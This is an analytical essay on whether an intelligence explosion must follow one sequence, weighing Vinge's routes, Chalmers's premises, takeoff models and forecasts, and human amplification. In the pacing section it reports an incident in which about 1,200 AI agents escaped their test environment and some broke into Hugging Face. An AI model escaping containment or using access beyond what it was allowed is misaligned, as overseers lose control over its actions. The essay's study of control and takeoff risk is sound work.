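# Must an intelligence explosion follow one line of development? Vinge's model and its alternatives

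## What Vinge predicted, and what "linear" means here

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence in which each improvement helps produce the next. It is the best-known mechanism behind the technological singularity, the name that the American mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave to the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and older ways of predicting the future fail. Vinge published his main essay on the subject in 1993. In the popular version, AI reaches the human level, passes it, and then improves itself through successive generations in a runaway process. This single sequence is only part of Vinge's prediction, and the rest of what he wrote allows quite different expectations about who or what becomes more intelligent, and how fast.

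### Good's argument and Vinge's essay

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces the idea of a quick machine takeover to Alan Turing in 1951, and the first description of an intelligence explosion to a 1959 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. The classic statement is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that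 someone would build one in the twentieth century.

The first step of this argument is very secure because, by definition, a machine that beats everyone at every intellectual task also beats everyone at designing machines. But we can't tell from the definition how long each redesign would take or how large an improvement it would bring.

Vinge, who taught at San Diego State University, took up Good's idea at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center sponsored in March 1993. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993) begins with hardware. Computers had improved along a remarkably steady curve for decades, but it was unclear how far they still had to go to match the brain. At an August 1992 workshop that Vinge described, most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that parity was ten to forty years away, or between 2002 and 2032. Of the rest, some thought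 the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while others suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case the hardware might fall short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge did not think hardware would be enough. He expected the software to take many false starts, so that a self-aware machine would arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains.

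Next comes the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. Vinge had little doubt that if people could build a machine equal to a human, they could build a better one shortly afterwards. Progress would then be driven by that greater intelligence instead of human intelligence, and would be much faster. Vinge compared the change to the rise of humans among the animals. Animals adapt mostly at the pace of natural selection, whereas people can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Finally, he saw no reason why the faster progress would not include creating still more intelligent entities, "on a still-shorter time scale". The result would be "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control".

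This last step turns a single advance into an explosion, and Vinge gave it the least support. The comparison with animals is evidence for one large jump in speed, but it does not show that a second jump would follow or that the intervals between jumps would shrink.

Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave dates because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such predictions for thirty years, always for some time safely in the future. In *Technological Singularity*, a reprint of the essay with notes from 2003, Vinge (2013) still found the range reasonable. He also stood by 2030 in *The Singularity* (2008), a special report in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, provided that no catastrophe came first. Vinge (2010) told an AI conference that his schedule had not changed.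 At the end of 2026, four years of Vinge's range remain.

The word "singularity" caused trouble from the start because it already had a meaning in mathematics, where it can refer to a finite time at which a quantity in a model grows without limit. Replying to critics in the late 1990s, Vinge denied that he expected anything to become infinite. He claimed only that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that people would find the progress after it harder to understand than any past advance. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counts nine meanings of the term in the literature, including infinite progress, which he finds hardly anyone considers plausible.

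### Three meanings of "linear"

People who call Vinge's picture linear may mean that its stages come in a fixed order, that growth follows a straight line, or that innovation runs one way, from research to product.

Theories of fixed stages have a long history outside technology. Godin (2013), in *Invention, Diffusion and Linear Models of Innovation*, describes the nineteenth-century anthropologists who held that every society climbs from savagery through barbarism to civilisation. On that view, all societies follow one path and differ only in how far along it they are. The single-sequence model has the same form. In Glenn Zorpette's introduction to the IEEE Spectrum report, for example, engineers build the first computer with greater-than-human intelligence, and then machines produce smarter machines, with new generations arriving in weeks or days instead of years or decades. Vinge gave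 this version himself in a 1995 *Wired* interview, held in Elon University's collection of predictions. In three sentences, he went from machines as smart as people to machines smarter than anyone, and then to the end of the human era.

"Linear" can also describe growth that adds the same amount every year, whereas exponential growth adds the same percentage. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, the inventor Ray Kurzweil complained of an "intuitive linear view" in which people expect the next fifty years to bring fifty years of progress at today's rate. When someone told him that a technology was a hundred years off, he would answer that a hundred years of progress at today's rate would take about twenty-five.

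Vinge's model is plainly not linear in this sense. He called the growth "exponential", but it is faster than that if successors arrive on ever shorter time scales and the improvement per generation does not shrink. Suppose that each generation of machines is 1.5 times as capable as the one before, and that the time needed to design and build the next one falls from two years to one year and then to six months. The yearly gain rises from about 22 per cent to 50 per cent and then to 125 per cent. This is super-exponential growth, meaning that the percentage rate of growth keeps rising.

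A fixed order of stages does not require acceleration, so someone can accept the order of events in the single-sequence model and reject the explosion. Sandberg shows this with a model in which human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence follows the straight line a + bt, where a is the starting level, b the yearly gain and t the time in years. If humans are at 100 on some scale, and machines start at 10 and gain 5 points a year, the machines draw level after 18 years and then pass humans at the same rate. Human observers might still feel a sudden leap, since people notice differences near their own level more readily than differences far below it.

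The remaining meaning comes from the study of innovation. *The Linear model of innovation* (Godin, 2006) traces the history of a model in which innovation starts with basic research, continues with applied research and development, and ends with production and diffusion. The US National Science Foundation adopted such a scheme in the early 1950s, writing that "each of the successive stages depends upon the preceding". The usual objection, also made in Works in Progress' *innovation is not linear*, is that science and invention influence each other far more than a one-way scheme allows.

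Vinge's model partly fits this scheme. Until the first superhuman intelligence exists, development runs in one direction. Better hardware makes new research possible, the research produces a new kind of mind, and the rest of the world has to adapt to it. After that, the new mind does the research itself. This creates a feedback loop, a process in which better AI speeds up some activity that in turn makes AI better. Vinge therefore predicts a linear order of stages but nonlinear growth, and his view of innovation is partly linear.

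### The routes Vinge listed

Even the fixed order of stages covers only some of what he wrote. The 1993 essay opens with four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might come about, and computers that wake up are just one of them. By 2008, in his article for the IEEE Spectrum report, the list had grown to five, and he expected the singularity to come from some combination of them:

- Artificial intelligence: people create superhuman intelligence in computers.
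- Intelligence amplification: interfaces between humans and computers raise human intelligence.
- Biomedicine: people improve the working of the brain directly.
- The Internet: humanity, together with its networks, computers and databases, becomes effective enough to count as a superhuman being.
- Digital Gaia: the network of microprocessors embedded in ordinary objects becomes effective enough to count as one.

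The first four match Vinge's 1993 list. Digital Gaia was the addition, although Vinge hinted at it in 1993 when he remarked that with enough networking it might seem as if "our artifacts as a whole had suddenly wakened". He also used "intelligence amplification" more broadly then, for networks as well as interfaces. Here the term covers any attempt to raise the intellectual power of humans with tools, interfaces or networks instead of building a separate mind. Vinge observed that people who talk about superhuman minds usually imagine an AI project, but he guessed at the time that the Internet was moving fastest and "may run us into the Singularity before anything else".

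That is closer to convergence than to a single fixed sequence of stages. Godin explains that opponents of the old stage theories used "convergence" to describe societies starting from different inventions and ending up with similar forms. By 2010 Vinge was describing the routes as "concurrent and interacting", and he thought that having so many of them was one of the strongest arguments that the singularity would happen.

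The argument that having several routes makes success more likely is weaker than it looks, because it holds only if the routes can fail separately. In 1993 Vinge wrote that all of them except the biological one depended largely on better computer hardware, and in his 2003 notes he added that the biological route depended on it indirectly. A long stall in hardware would therefore hurt all of them.

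### Hard and soft takeoff

Vinge also left the speed open. Takeoff is the period in which AI passes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, and he applied the word to the other routes as well. A hard takeoff is very fast and a soft one is gradual, but his timescales for them changed. In 2003 he gave a hard takeoff a few hundred hours and a soft one decades, perhaps more than a century. In a September 2005 talk at a conference on accelerating change, Vinge (2005) shortened a hard takeoff to perhaps less than 100 hours, with no obvious warning signs, and a soft one to years, with a beginning and end that people might dispute even afterwards. Neither pair of definitions covers a transition that takes six months.

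Vinge leaned towards expecting the hard version but hoped for the soft one, which would leave time to plan. In a passage from the 2008 article that appears in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*, he imagined a research group whose experiment finally works and changes the world within hours. To argue that this was possible, he cited the speed at which malicious software had already spread across the Internet and, again, the rise of humans among the animals. Both examples show that something new can outpace everything around it, but they aren't evidence about how long it takes to design a better mind.

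Vinge treated this picture as one of several possible futures. In an April 2005 talk to computing professionals, Vinge (2005) gave some rules for "defending against futurology foolishness". One was "Don't buy a single grand projection". Another was to distrust trend extrapolation, however sophisticated, although his own dates rested largely on a hardware trend. He recommended working out several credible scenarios and watching for symptoms of each, and he admitted that even this would not cover every surprise. In the talk, he discussed the singularity alongside three other futures, including one in which hardware progress levels off. He considered the singularity the most likely non-disastrous outcome, but by September he was also calling it "not at all a sure thing".

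### The positions in the debate

Responses to Vinge's prediction differ over both the route to superintelligence and the speed of progress. Defenders of the single-sequence model expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches humans across a wide range of intellectual tasks, to lead to superintelligence, which greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every intellectual field. They expect this to happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, with or without humans in the process. Other writers propose routes through enhanced human brains, or through networks of people and machines in which no single mind stands out. Some accept the idea of feedback but see several loops, in software, chips and industry, each with its own generation time. Advocates of gradual acceleration doubt that anything special happens at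 the human level. Sceptics expect an S-curve, growth that starts slowly, speeds up, and levels off near a limit. Much of the disagreement is about the returns to research, meaning how much further progress a given increase in research effort or ability produces, and about how much a shortage of compute, the computing power used to train AI, run it and carry out experiments, would limit that progress.

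## The case for a single sequence of self-improving machines

Vinge gave little support for the step from one superhuman machine to a runaway series of them. The philosopher David Chalmers made the most careful attempt to support it in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He restated Good's paragraph as premises and a conclusion, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

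### From human level to superintelligence

Chalmers defines three levels of machine intelligence. "AI", in his usage, is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his other name for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises:

- Equivalence: there will be AI before long.
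- Extension: if there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
- Amplification: if there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.

If all three hold, there will be AI++. Chalmers lets "before long" mean within centuries and "soon after" mean within decades, so the argument doesn't depend on Vinge's dates or a hard takeoff. He also makes an exception for "defeaters", which are anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to ban the research.

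Chalmers gives two arguments for equivalence. If the brain is a machine, people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce human behaviour. And since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Neither argument establishes when this will happen. He thought the bottleneck was software, and in 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over a half.

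The extension premise rests on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. If human-level AI comes from such a method, AI+ follows almost by definition, so the main claim is that human-level AI will come from one. Biological reproduction isn't extendible, because parents create human-level intelligence but can't produce geniuses by getting better at reproducing. Copying a brain isn't either, because a perfect copy is only as intelligent as the original. Programs, learning algorithms and simulated evolution look more promising, because people have nearly always found ways to improve them. Chalmers also allows that a method that can't be extended could help researchers find one that can.

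Chalmers argues for amplification by repeating Good's reasoning one generation at a time, with each machine building a successor that exceeds it by at least as much as it exceeds its own maker. This requires what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. But if the gain starts at 10 per cent and halves with each generation, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above the starting point.

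Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he still finds the proportionality thesis plausible. He argues that even among humans, a modest difference in design ability can decide whether someone produces a computer or nothing important, as comparing Alan Turing with an average person suggests. This is decent evidence that talent matters a great deal at a given moment, but the thesis depends on whether the next improvement will be harder to find than the last, which the comparison doesn't show.

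The argument does not require general intelligence. According to Chalmers, it is enough that some capacity amplifies itself and that other capacities people care about increase with it. Programming ability might be such a capacity, if better programmers can build still better programmers. In principle, the process could begin below the human level. Modern versions of the single-sequence model adopt this idea, with skill at AI research as the self-amplifying capacity.

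### Why the steps might get shorter

So far nothing in the argument makes the sequence accelerate. Chalmers treats that as a separate idea, the "speed explosion", which he credits to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. He quotes a compact version that Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, published in 1996. Suppose that it takes two years of work to double the speed of computers, and that machines at the human level take over the work. After two years their speed doubles. They now get through two years of work in one calendar year, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the next three months. The total is

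2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

The sum never exceeds four years, however many doublings it includes. After ten doublings, the machines run about a thousand times as fast as at the start, and only a day and a half of the four years remains. The model therefore has a mathematical singularity at the four-year mark. Chalmers expects physical limits to stop any real process before then, but he doubts that human thought is anywhere near those limits.

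Solomonoff's own model, which Solomonoff (1985) set out in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, works through the number of researchers instead of their speed. He assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years with the computer scientists of his day. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, it would halve every two years. Let c be the size of the whole research community, with the human one counted as 1, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. If R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers, then

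dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac,

where t is time in years and A is a constant that gives the four-year halving when c stays at 1. More researchers make computing cheaper, and cheaper computing pays for more researchers. For any positive R, c becomes infinite at a finite time. Solomonoff's central case put that time about 11 years after the starting point, which he defined by the price of enough hardware for ten thousand human-level machines falling to $100 million. With ten times the spending it took under five years, and with a tenth of it, more than twenty-one.

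He did not believe in the infinity, since such results usually mean the equations have broken down, but he did think it very likely that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. However, the equations favour fast growth by assuming that twice as many researchers always improve computing twice as fast, with no allowance for ideas getting harder to find. They also assume that each gain speeds up research immediately. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that a mathematical singularity requires the time each feedback cycle takes to shrink rapidly towards zero.

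### Returns on reinvested intelligence

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much an AI gains by using its intelligence to make itself more intelligent. He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A reaction dies away if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is below 1, and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes.

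The reaction grew that slowly only because a small fraction of the neutrons, about 0.6 per cent, arrived late. Without them k would have been below 1. If the prompt neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the speed of the reaction depended on the neutrons' delay as well as on k. Yudkowsky applies the same distinction to AI. Gains from rewriting software or taking over more existing computers are prompt, while gains that need a new chip factory come late.

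He sketches three outcomes. In a "fizzle", each improvement brings so little further improvement that progress gradually stops. In a "combustion", returns stay slightly above the break-even point and growth speeds up gradually across the whole economy. In an "explosion", returns come quickly and are far above that point, and one AI system improves much faster than everything else.

Yudkowsky argues for an intelligence explosion partly from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that larger gains in intelligence did not require exponentially more effort. He also argues that humans have never been able to use science to give themselves bigger brains or faster neurons. They developed everything from agriculture to computers with much the same brains, whereas an AI could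 improve its own hardware.

I think the point about reinvestment is the stronger of the two, because it gives a specific reason why the history of economic growth might be a poor guide to AI. The evolutionary comparison, which Yudkowsky calls heavily oversimplified, concerns returns to natural selection, and research may face quite different obstacles. Neither argument gives a value for k. Yudkowsky presented the size of the returns as an open problem and proposed that each side state its assumptions precisely enough for evidence to refute them.

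### The modern sequence

Recent forecasters have replaced "AI" and "AI+" with milestones in AI research. The best known appear in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which self-improving AI reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. The accompanying *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI help or extra compute for training, then divides that time by the expected speedup from AI. Its dates assume that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027.

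| Milestone | What the AI can do | Speed-up of software progress | Human-only time to the next milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Match the best human coder in AI research, faster and in many copies | 5 times | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Match the best human researcher in the same way | 25 times | 19 years | July 2027 |
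| Superintelligent AI researcher | Far surpass the best human researcher | 250 times | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Far surpass the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 times | – | April 2028 |

The superhuman coder speeds up coding perhaps a hundredfold, but research as a whole only fivefold, because people still choose the experiments and everyone has to wait for results. Developers use the faster progress to build training tasks for the missing research skills, such as managing a team or predicting how an experiment will turn out. Once AI has those skills too, human judgement no longer slows the work. Getting from there to the superintelligent researcher would take nineteen years at the human pace, or about nine months at 25 times that pace. The forecast is only four months, because the speed-up keeps rising on the way. The remaining work, extending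 this ability from AI research to every other kind of thinking, then goes at least 250 times as fast as people could manage.

The median dates look more precise than they are. For the last gap of 95 years, the authors' 80 per cent range runs from 2.4 to a million years, and their range for the arrival of superintelligence extends beyond 2100. In December 2025 they added a note that the forecast relied substantially on intuition.

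Its successor, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), has a similar order of stages but explains the progress between them differently. An "automated coder" first replaces a company's entire coding staff. Experiments then become so quick to set up that the supply of compute for running them limits progress, and further gains in coding matter less. From that point, progress comes from better "research taste", the ability to choose good directions and learn the most from each experiment. When AI matches the best human taste, it can do all AI research without people. The remaining stages are the superintelligent researcher, then an AI that equals top experts in virtually every field, and finally superintelligence.

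The last stretch is explosive if taste improves quickly enough that each doubling of ability takes less time than the last, even with no more compute. If ideas become harder to find faster than taste improves, the explosion stalls until more compute arrives. Simulations with the model produce both results. After adjusting for what the model leaves out, Lifland, one of the people most closely associated with the single sequence, estimated a 30 per cent chance of getting from the automated coder to superintelligence within a year, and a 60 per cent chance within three.

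The model also moved the forecast for full automation of coding three to five years later, but the forecasters have since changed their minds again. Their November 2026 update, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites, is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

The idea now has support well beyond this group. On 28 September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warned in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that automated research and development might compress years of AI progress into months or less. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity, as Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close*.

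Chan and colleagues describe a mechanism close to Solomonoff's, with software in place of hardware. Better AI enlarges the research workforce, which then produces better AI. They estimate the size of this workforce from the roughly ten trillion tokens, or fragments of text, that OpenAI's computers can generate in a day. At about 500,000 tokens for a day of a human researcher's work, that is equivalent to some 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction, and assume that an AI with expert research skills would cost no more to run than today's systems.

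They estimate that software progress now doubles the efficiency of training every 4.5 months, and they take figures for the returns to research from earlier studies of three areas of AI. Using the average of those figures, each doubling after full automation would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before, compared with 50 per cent in Yudkowsky's series. Nine doublings would take about 17 months, after which progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

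This is the most concrete version of the case, but its margins of error are wide. In two of the three areas, the 90 per cent range for the returns includes values at which progress would slow rather than accelerate. The calculation also leaves out shortages of compute and data. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say that the gains from automation have not yet reached the level that would set off an explosion, although they think newer systems are probably getting close.

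### Does the same method keep working?

Every version of the sequence assumes that whatever produced one generation can produce the next, or lead to something that will. Recent AI development tests this assumption, because developers have already had to change their method. For years they relied heavily on Internet text and expert demonstrations. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of Internet data to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028, and people may struggle to demonstrate skills they don't have. In mathematics and coding, developers now have models attempt problems themselves and learn from whether they succeed.

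This supports Chalmers's extension premise, because a method that relied on human examples gave way to one that doesn't need a human who can already do the task. But the new method works best where someone can check an answer quickly and cheaply. An AI system can test whether a change to a training program helps, while a biologist may have to wait for a slow and noisy experiment. The sequence could therefore advance far in AI research while other abilities lag. Chalmers raised this possibility when he asked whether other capacities would rise with the one that amplifies itself.

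There may be a similar gap between coder and researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 30 per cent chance that this step would need new science, perhaps because research demands learning from fewer examples, or because good research is much harder to grade than working code. They guessed that people would take two to fifteen years to solve such a problem without AI help. Faster coding would help, but a speed-up estimated for ordinary research may not apply to finding a new approach.

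It is also somewhat unclear what "the method" has been, because the generations of AI that people extrapolate from came from better software together with rapidly growing compute. Some software advances, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models, give large benefits only when there is a great deal of compute for training. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that past estimates may credit software with gains that depended on more compute. An explosion through software alone would have to continue the sequence while compute stayed nearly constant, and nobody has yet seen how well that works.

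So the extension premise looks fairly secure in fields where answers are easy to check, but the amplification premise looks much less secure. Developers have found new methods when old ones reached their limits, but that doesn't show that each new generation will make the next one as easy to improve as itself.

### Does competition make it unstoppable?

Vinge thought that if machines could improve themselves in this way, people would be unable to prevent it. He wrote in 1993 that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. He argued that the economic, military and artistic advantages of each advance in automation were so great that a law against it would only ensure that someone else achieved it first.

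Cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point agreed, in discussion with Chalmers, that the American government would not try to prevent human-level AI, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build it first. Yet Chalmers thought that lack of motivation and active prevention were more likely to stop an intelligence explosion than any technical limit.

Vinge's argument is strong against a country or company stopping alone. It is weaker against an agreement that rivals can verify, because the fear of being overtaken then gives each side a reason to want the others bound too. The argument also depends on winning being an advantage, and a developer that expects to lose control of its own system has less to gain from finishing first. Even where competition makes a development very hard to prevent, delaying it may still be possible.

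Several proposals from 2026 aim to slow AI development. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider limits on how much AI capabilities may rise in a given period, and ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a general pause. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), he proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor.

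A wait of that length hardly matters if a generation takes two years. But in Yudkowsky's series the fifth doubling takes about six and a half weeks, so from then on the wait would be longer than the work itself. If every generation required the wait, there could be no more than six generations a year. In the *AI 2027* forecast, waits after each of the three milestones before superintelligence would add six to nine months to a thirteen-month takeoff. The delay would probably be shorter, since older models could continue research in the meantime. Developers might also advance in steps too small to count as "much stronger", so the definition of that phrase matters almost as much as the length of the wait.

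Some evidence suggests that companies can stop, at least for a while. Stan reported in September 2026 that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after about 1,200 of its agents got out of their test environment and some broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. That counts against the idea that competition overrides every other concern. But getting one company to pause after an embarrassing incident is much easier than placing a lasting limit on all of them.

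Vinge's objection still applies to any rule that covers only some of the competitors, so the pacing proposals depend heavily on verification. Chan and colleagues call for tools to check compliance with future domestic and international agreements. The research organisation RAND recommends similar technology in its 2026 strategy for the United States, which Clark (2026) summarises in *Import AI 473*. The strategy is also meant to secure American geopolitical advantage, so a government that followed it might build the means to verify a slowdown and still decline to join one.

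## Routes that start from the human brain

Chalmers, Solomonoff and Yudkowsky all wrote about machines that improve machines. Vinge suspected that amplifying human intelligence was an easier route to superhuman intelligence. He argued in 1993 that amplification starts from a brain in which evolution has already solved the hardest problems, and that building on it "ought to be easier than figuring out what we really are" and then making machines that match. He also thought amplification was already happening unnoticed, because every better way of finding or sharing information adds to natural intelligence. He guessed that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test.

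But the brain is hard to modify because nobody has a design document for it, which limits its advantage as a starting point. Vinge also assumed that AI researchers would first have to work out what people are. Modern developers mostly skipped that step by training AI on human writing, so AI, too, could build on solutions that people had already found.

Whether amplifying human intelligence could lead to an intelligence explosion depends on how long each improvement takes and whether the improved mind can help make the next one.

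### People working with machines

The simplest kind of amplification gives a person a capable program to work with. Each cycle takes as long as producing better software, now a matter of months. The person and program can also work on their own successor, as programmers do when they use AI to write AI software. In theory, then, this route's feedback loop is as short as that of AI itself.

Vinge proposed letting human-machine teams into chess tournaments to find out how much a person could add to a strong program. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) recounts that Garry Kasparov, then world champion, introduced "advanced chess" in 1998, in which a player consults chess engines during the game. Eight "freestyle" tournaments, open to people, programs and teams of both, followed between 2005 and 2008. According to Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, human-machine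 teams consistently came first, even though the programs were already stronger than any human.

The computer scientist Kenneth Regan later used a newer engine to evaluate the play. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he compared 850 performances from those tournaments with about as many by engines playing alone in the same years. Freestyle entrants produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the newer engine's preferred moves. But when Regan measured the size of the errors, the freestyle entrants did slightly worse than the engines playing alone. So their advantage in results was real, but their advantage in the quality of the moves was probably quite small.

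The advantage of human-computer chess teams over computers alone didn't last. The person's job was usually to decide which program to trust when several disagreed, and engines eventually became so strong that this stopped helping. The choice matters again because today's engines work on different principles, but Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) points out that a program now makes it.

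Correspondence chess shows how far the human contribution has shrunk. Players have days to think and may use engines. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with twelve more wins than losses. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes winning the thirty-second with only two more, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error. He attributes the narrower margin to the neural-network engines of the previous two years. In *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, Tani (2026) told the sport's federation that 54 per cent of the games in the current final had finished, all of them drawn. These draws don't prove that people add nothing, since near-perfect chess probably ends in a draw anyway, but whatever people add is no longer enough to win a game.

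Shoresh and Loewenstein found a possible reason in a simulation. They paired Maia, a program that imitates strong amateur players, with Leela, which learned chess only by playing against itself. When the two disagreed, a "manager" program chose between their moves. With partners of similar strength, the team scored 54 per cent against another engine, while Maia alone scored 40 and Leela 35. A somewhat stronger Leela reduced the benefit, and a much stronger one removed it. The weaker partner's moves still helped when the manager could simulate the opponent's replies in advance, but ordinary managers could not tell when to choose those moves.

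Experiments outside chess show a similar pattern. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experimental studies. On average, humans and AI working together scored 0.23 lower than the better of the two alone, measured in Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the usual spread of scores. Combining them helped where humans alone outperformed AI and hurt where AI alone outperformed humans.

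Two years later, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone. Only 171 results also covered AI working alone, and in those, people with AI scored 0.35 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The margins of error are too wide to say that this shortfall has grown since 2024. Teams tended to do better when they divided the work, although this is only a correlation. The studies don't measure long-term effects on learning or on an organisation's performance, so they are indirect evidence about teams of AI researchers.

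Human-machine teams can speed up their own improvement, but nearly all of that improvement happens in the machine. If people must still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, the team can never work more than ten times as fast as before, however good the software becomes. The only way past that limit is to remove the people, which turns this route into the AI route.

People can keep some of what they learn from machines. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* describes how researchers identified chess concepts that did not appear in human games and taught them to players, who could then use them without an engine. Such gains grow only as fast as people learn.

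### Links into the brain

A brain-computer interface records signals from neurons and translates them into text or movement, or sends signals to neurons. Vinge thought that a link carrying 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke patients, and that one into the optic nerve might carry about a million bits a second. The faster link would need a huge web of very precisely placed electrodes, and adding it to the brain's existing senses would be far harder.

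In trials, researchers have mostly tried to restore abilities that patients have lost. In 2023 a team led by Francis Willett at Stanford University decoded the attempted speech of a woman with motor neurone disease at 62 words a minute, with about one word in four wrong. Ordinary conversation is around 160 words a minute. At roughly ten bits a word, her rate was about ten bits a second, a tenth of Vinge's modest figure. A team at the University of California, Davis, reported 97.5 per cent accuracy with another patient in 2024.

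These results matter a great deal to people who can't speak, but they provide little evidence about superhuman thought. A healthy person already has speech, hands and eyes, and a faster connection helps only if the connection is what limits them. If someone needs an hour to understand a proof, receiving the text faster won't reduce that to a minute.

The cycle is also slow. Decoding software can improve within months, but a new implant needs surgery and clinical trials that usually take years. An interface that made healthy researchers more productive could speed up work on its successor, but it wouldn't shorten the time needed to find out whether an implant is safe. Vinge suggested that a developing brain might make better use of a high-bandwidth link and proposed starting with animal embryos. In people, that approach would make each cycle last as long as a childhood.

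### Choosing and editing embryos

Genetic selection uses in vitro fertilisation. A laboratory reads the DNA of several embryos and gives each a polygenic score, which adds up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants. Parents then choose the embryo with the highest score.

Simple arithmetic gives the expected gain. Suppose a score explains a share v of the variation in IQ through genes that act directly on the child. Embryos from the same parents differ less than unrelated people do, with about half the genetic variation. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, and the best of ten random draws lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The gain over an average embryo is therefore

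1.54 × 15 × √(v/2).

The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* uses a large study of siblings to estimate that v is at most 14 per cent. With that value, the formula gives about 6 points for ten embryos and only about 7.4 for twenty. *Embryo selection* had earlier estimated about 3 points with the best score available in 2016, and an upper limit of 9.

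Companies already sell embryo selection by estimated IQ. Nucleus Genomics advertises a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos, but Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* explains that this compares the best embryo with the worst. The expected gain over an average embryo is about 7.2 points. Nucleus says that its score explains 19 per cent of the variation, which is above The Infinitesimal's ceiling. Short, noisy intelligence tests could have made that ceiling too low, or the company's figure may be too high.

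Neither estimate comes from following selected children as they grow up. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine said that the evidence did not support the accuracy, safety or clinical value of such screening. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, writes that most scores come from data on people of European descent and predict less well for others. The variants' effects can also change with the environment, so a score fitted to one generation may be inaccurate for the next.

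Still, a small shift in the average can have a large effect at the extremes. If every child gained 7 points and the spread stayed the same, about four times as many people would score above 145. That could matter for research, but nearly every parent would have to take part.

Genetic enhancement has a feedback loop, because cleverer geneticists might find better methods, but they have to grow up first. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports that Genomic Prediction announced the first baby selected with a polygenic score in 2021. That child won't be 25 until the mid-2040s.

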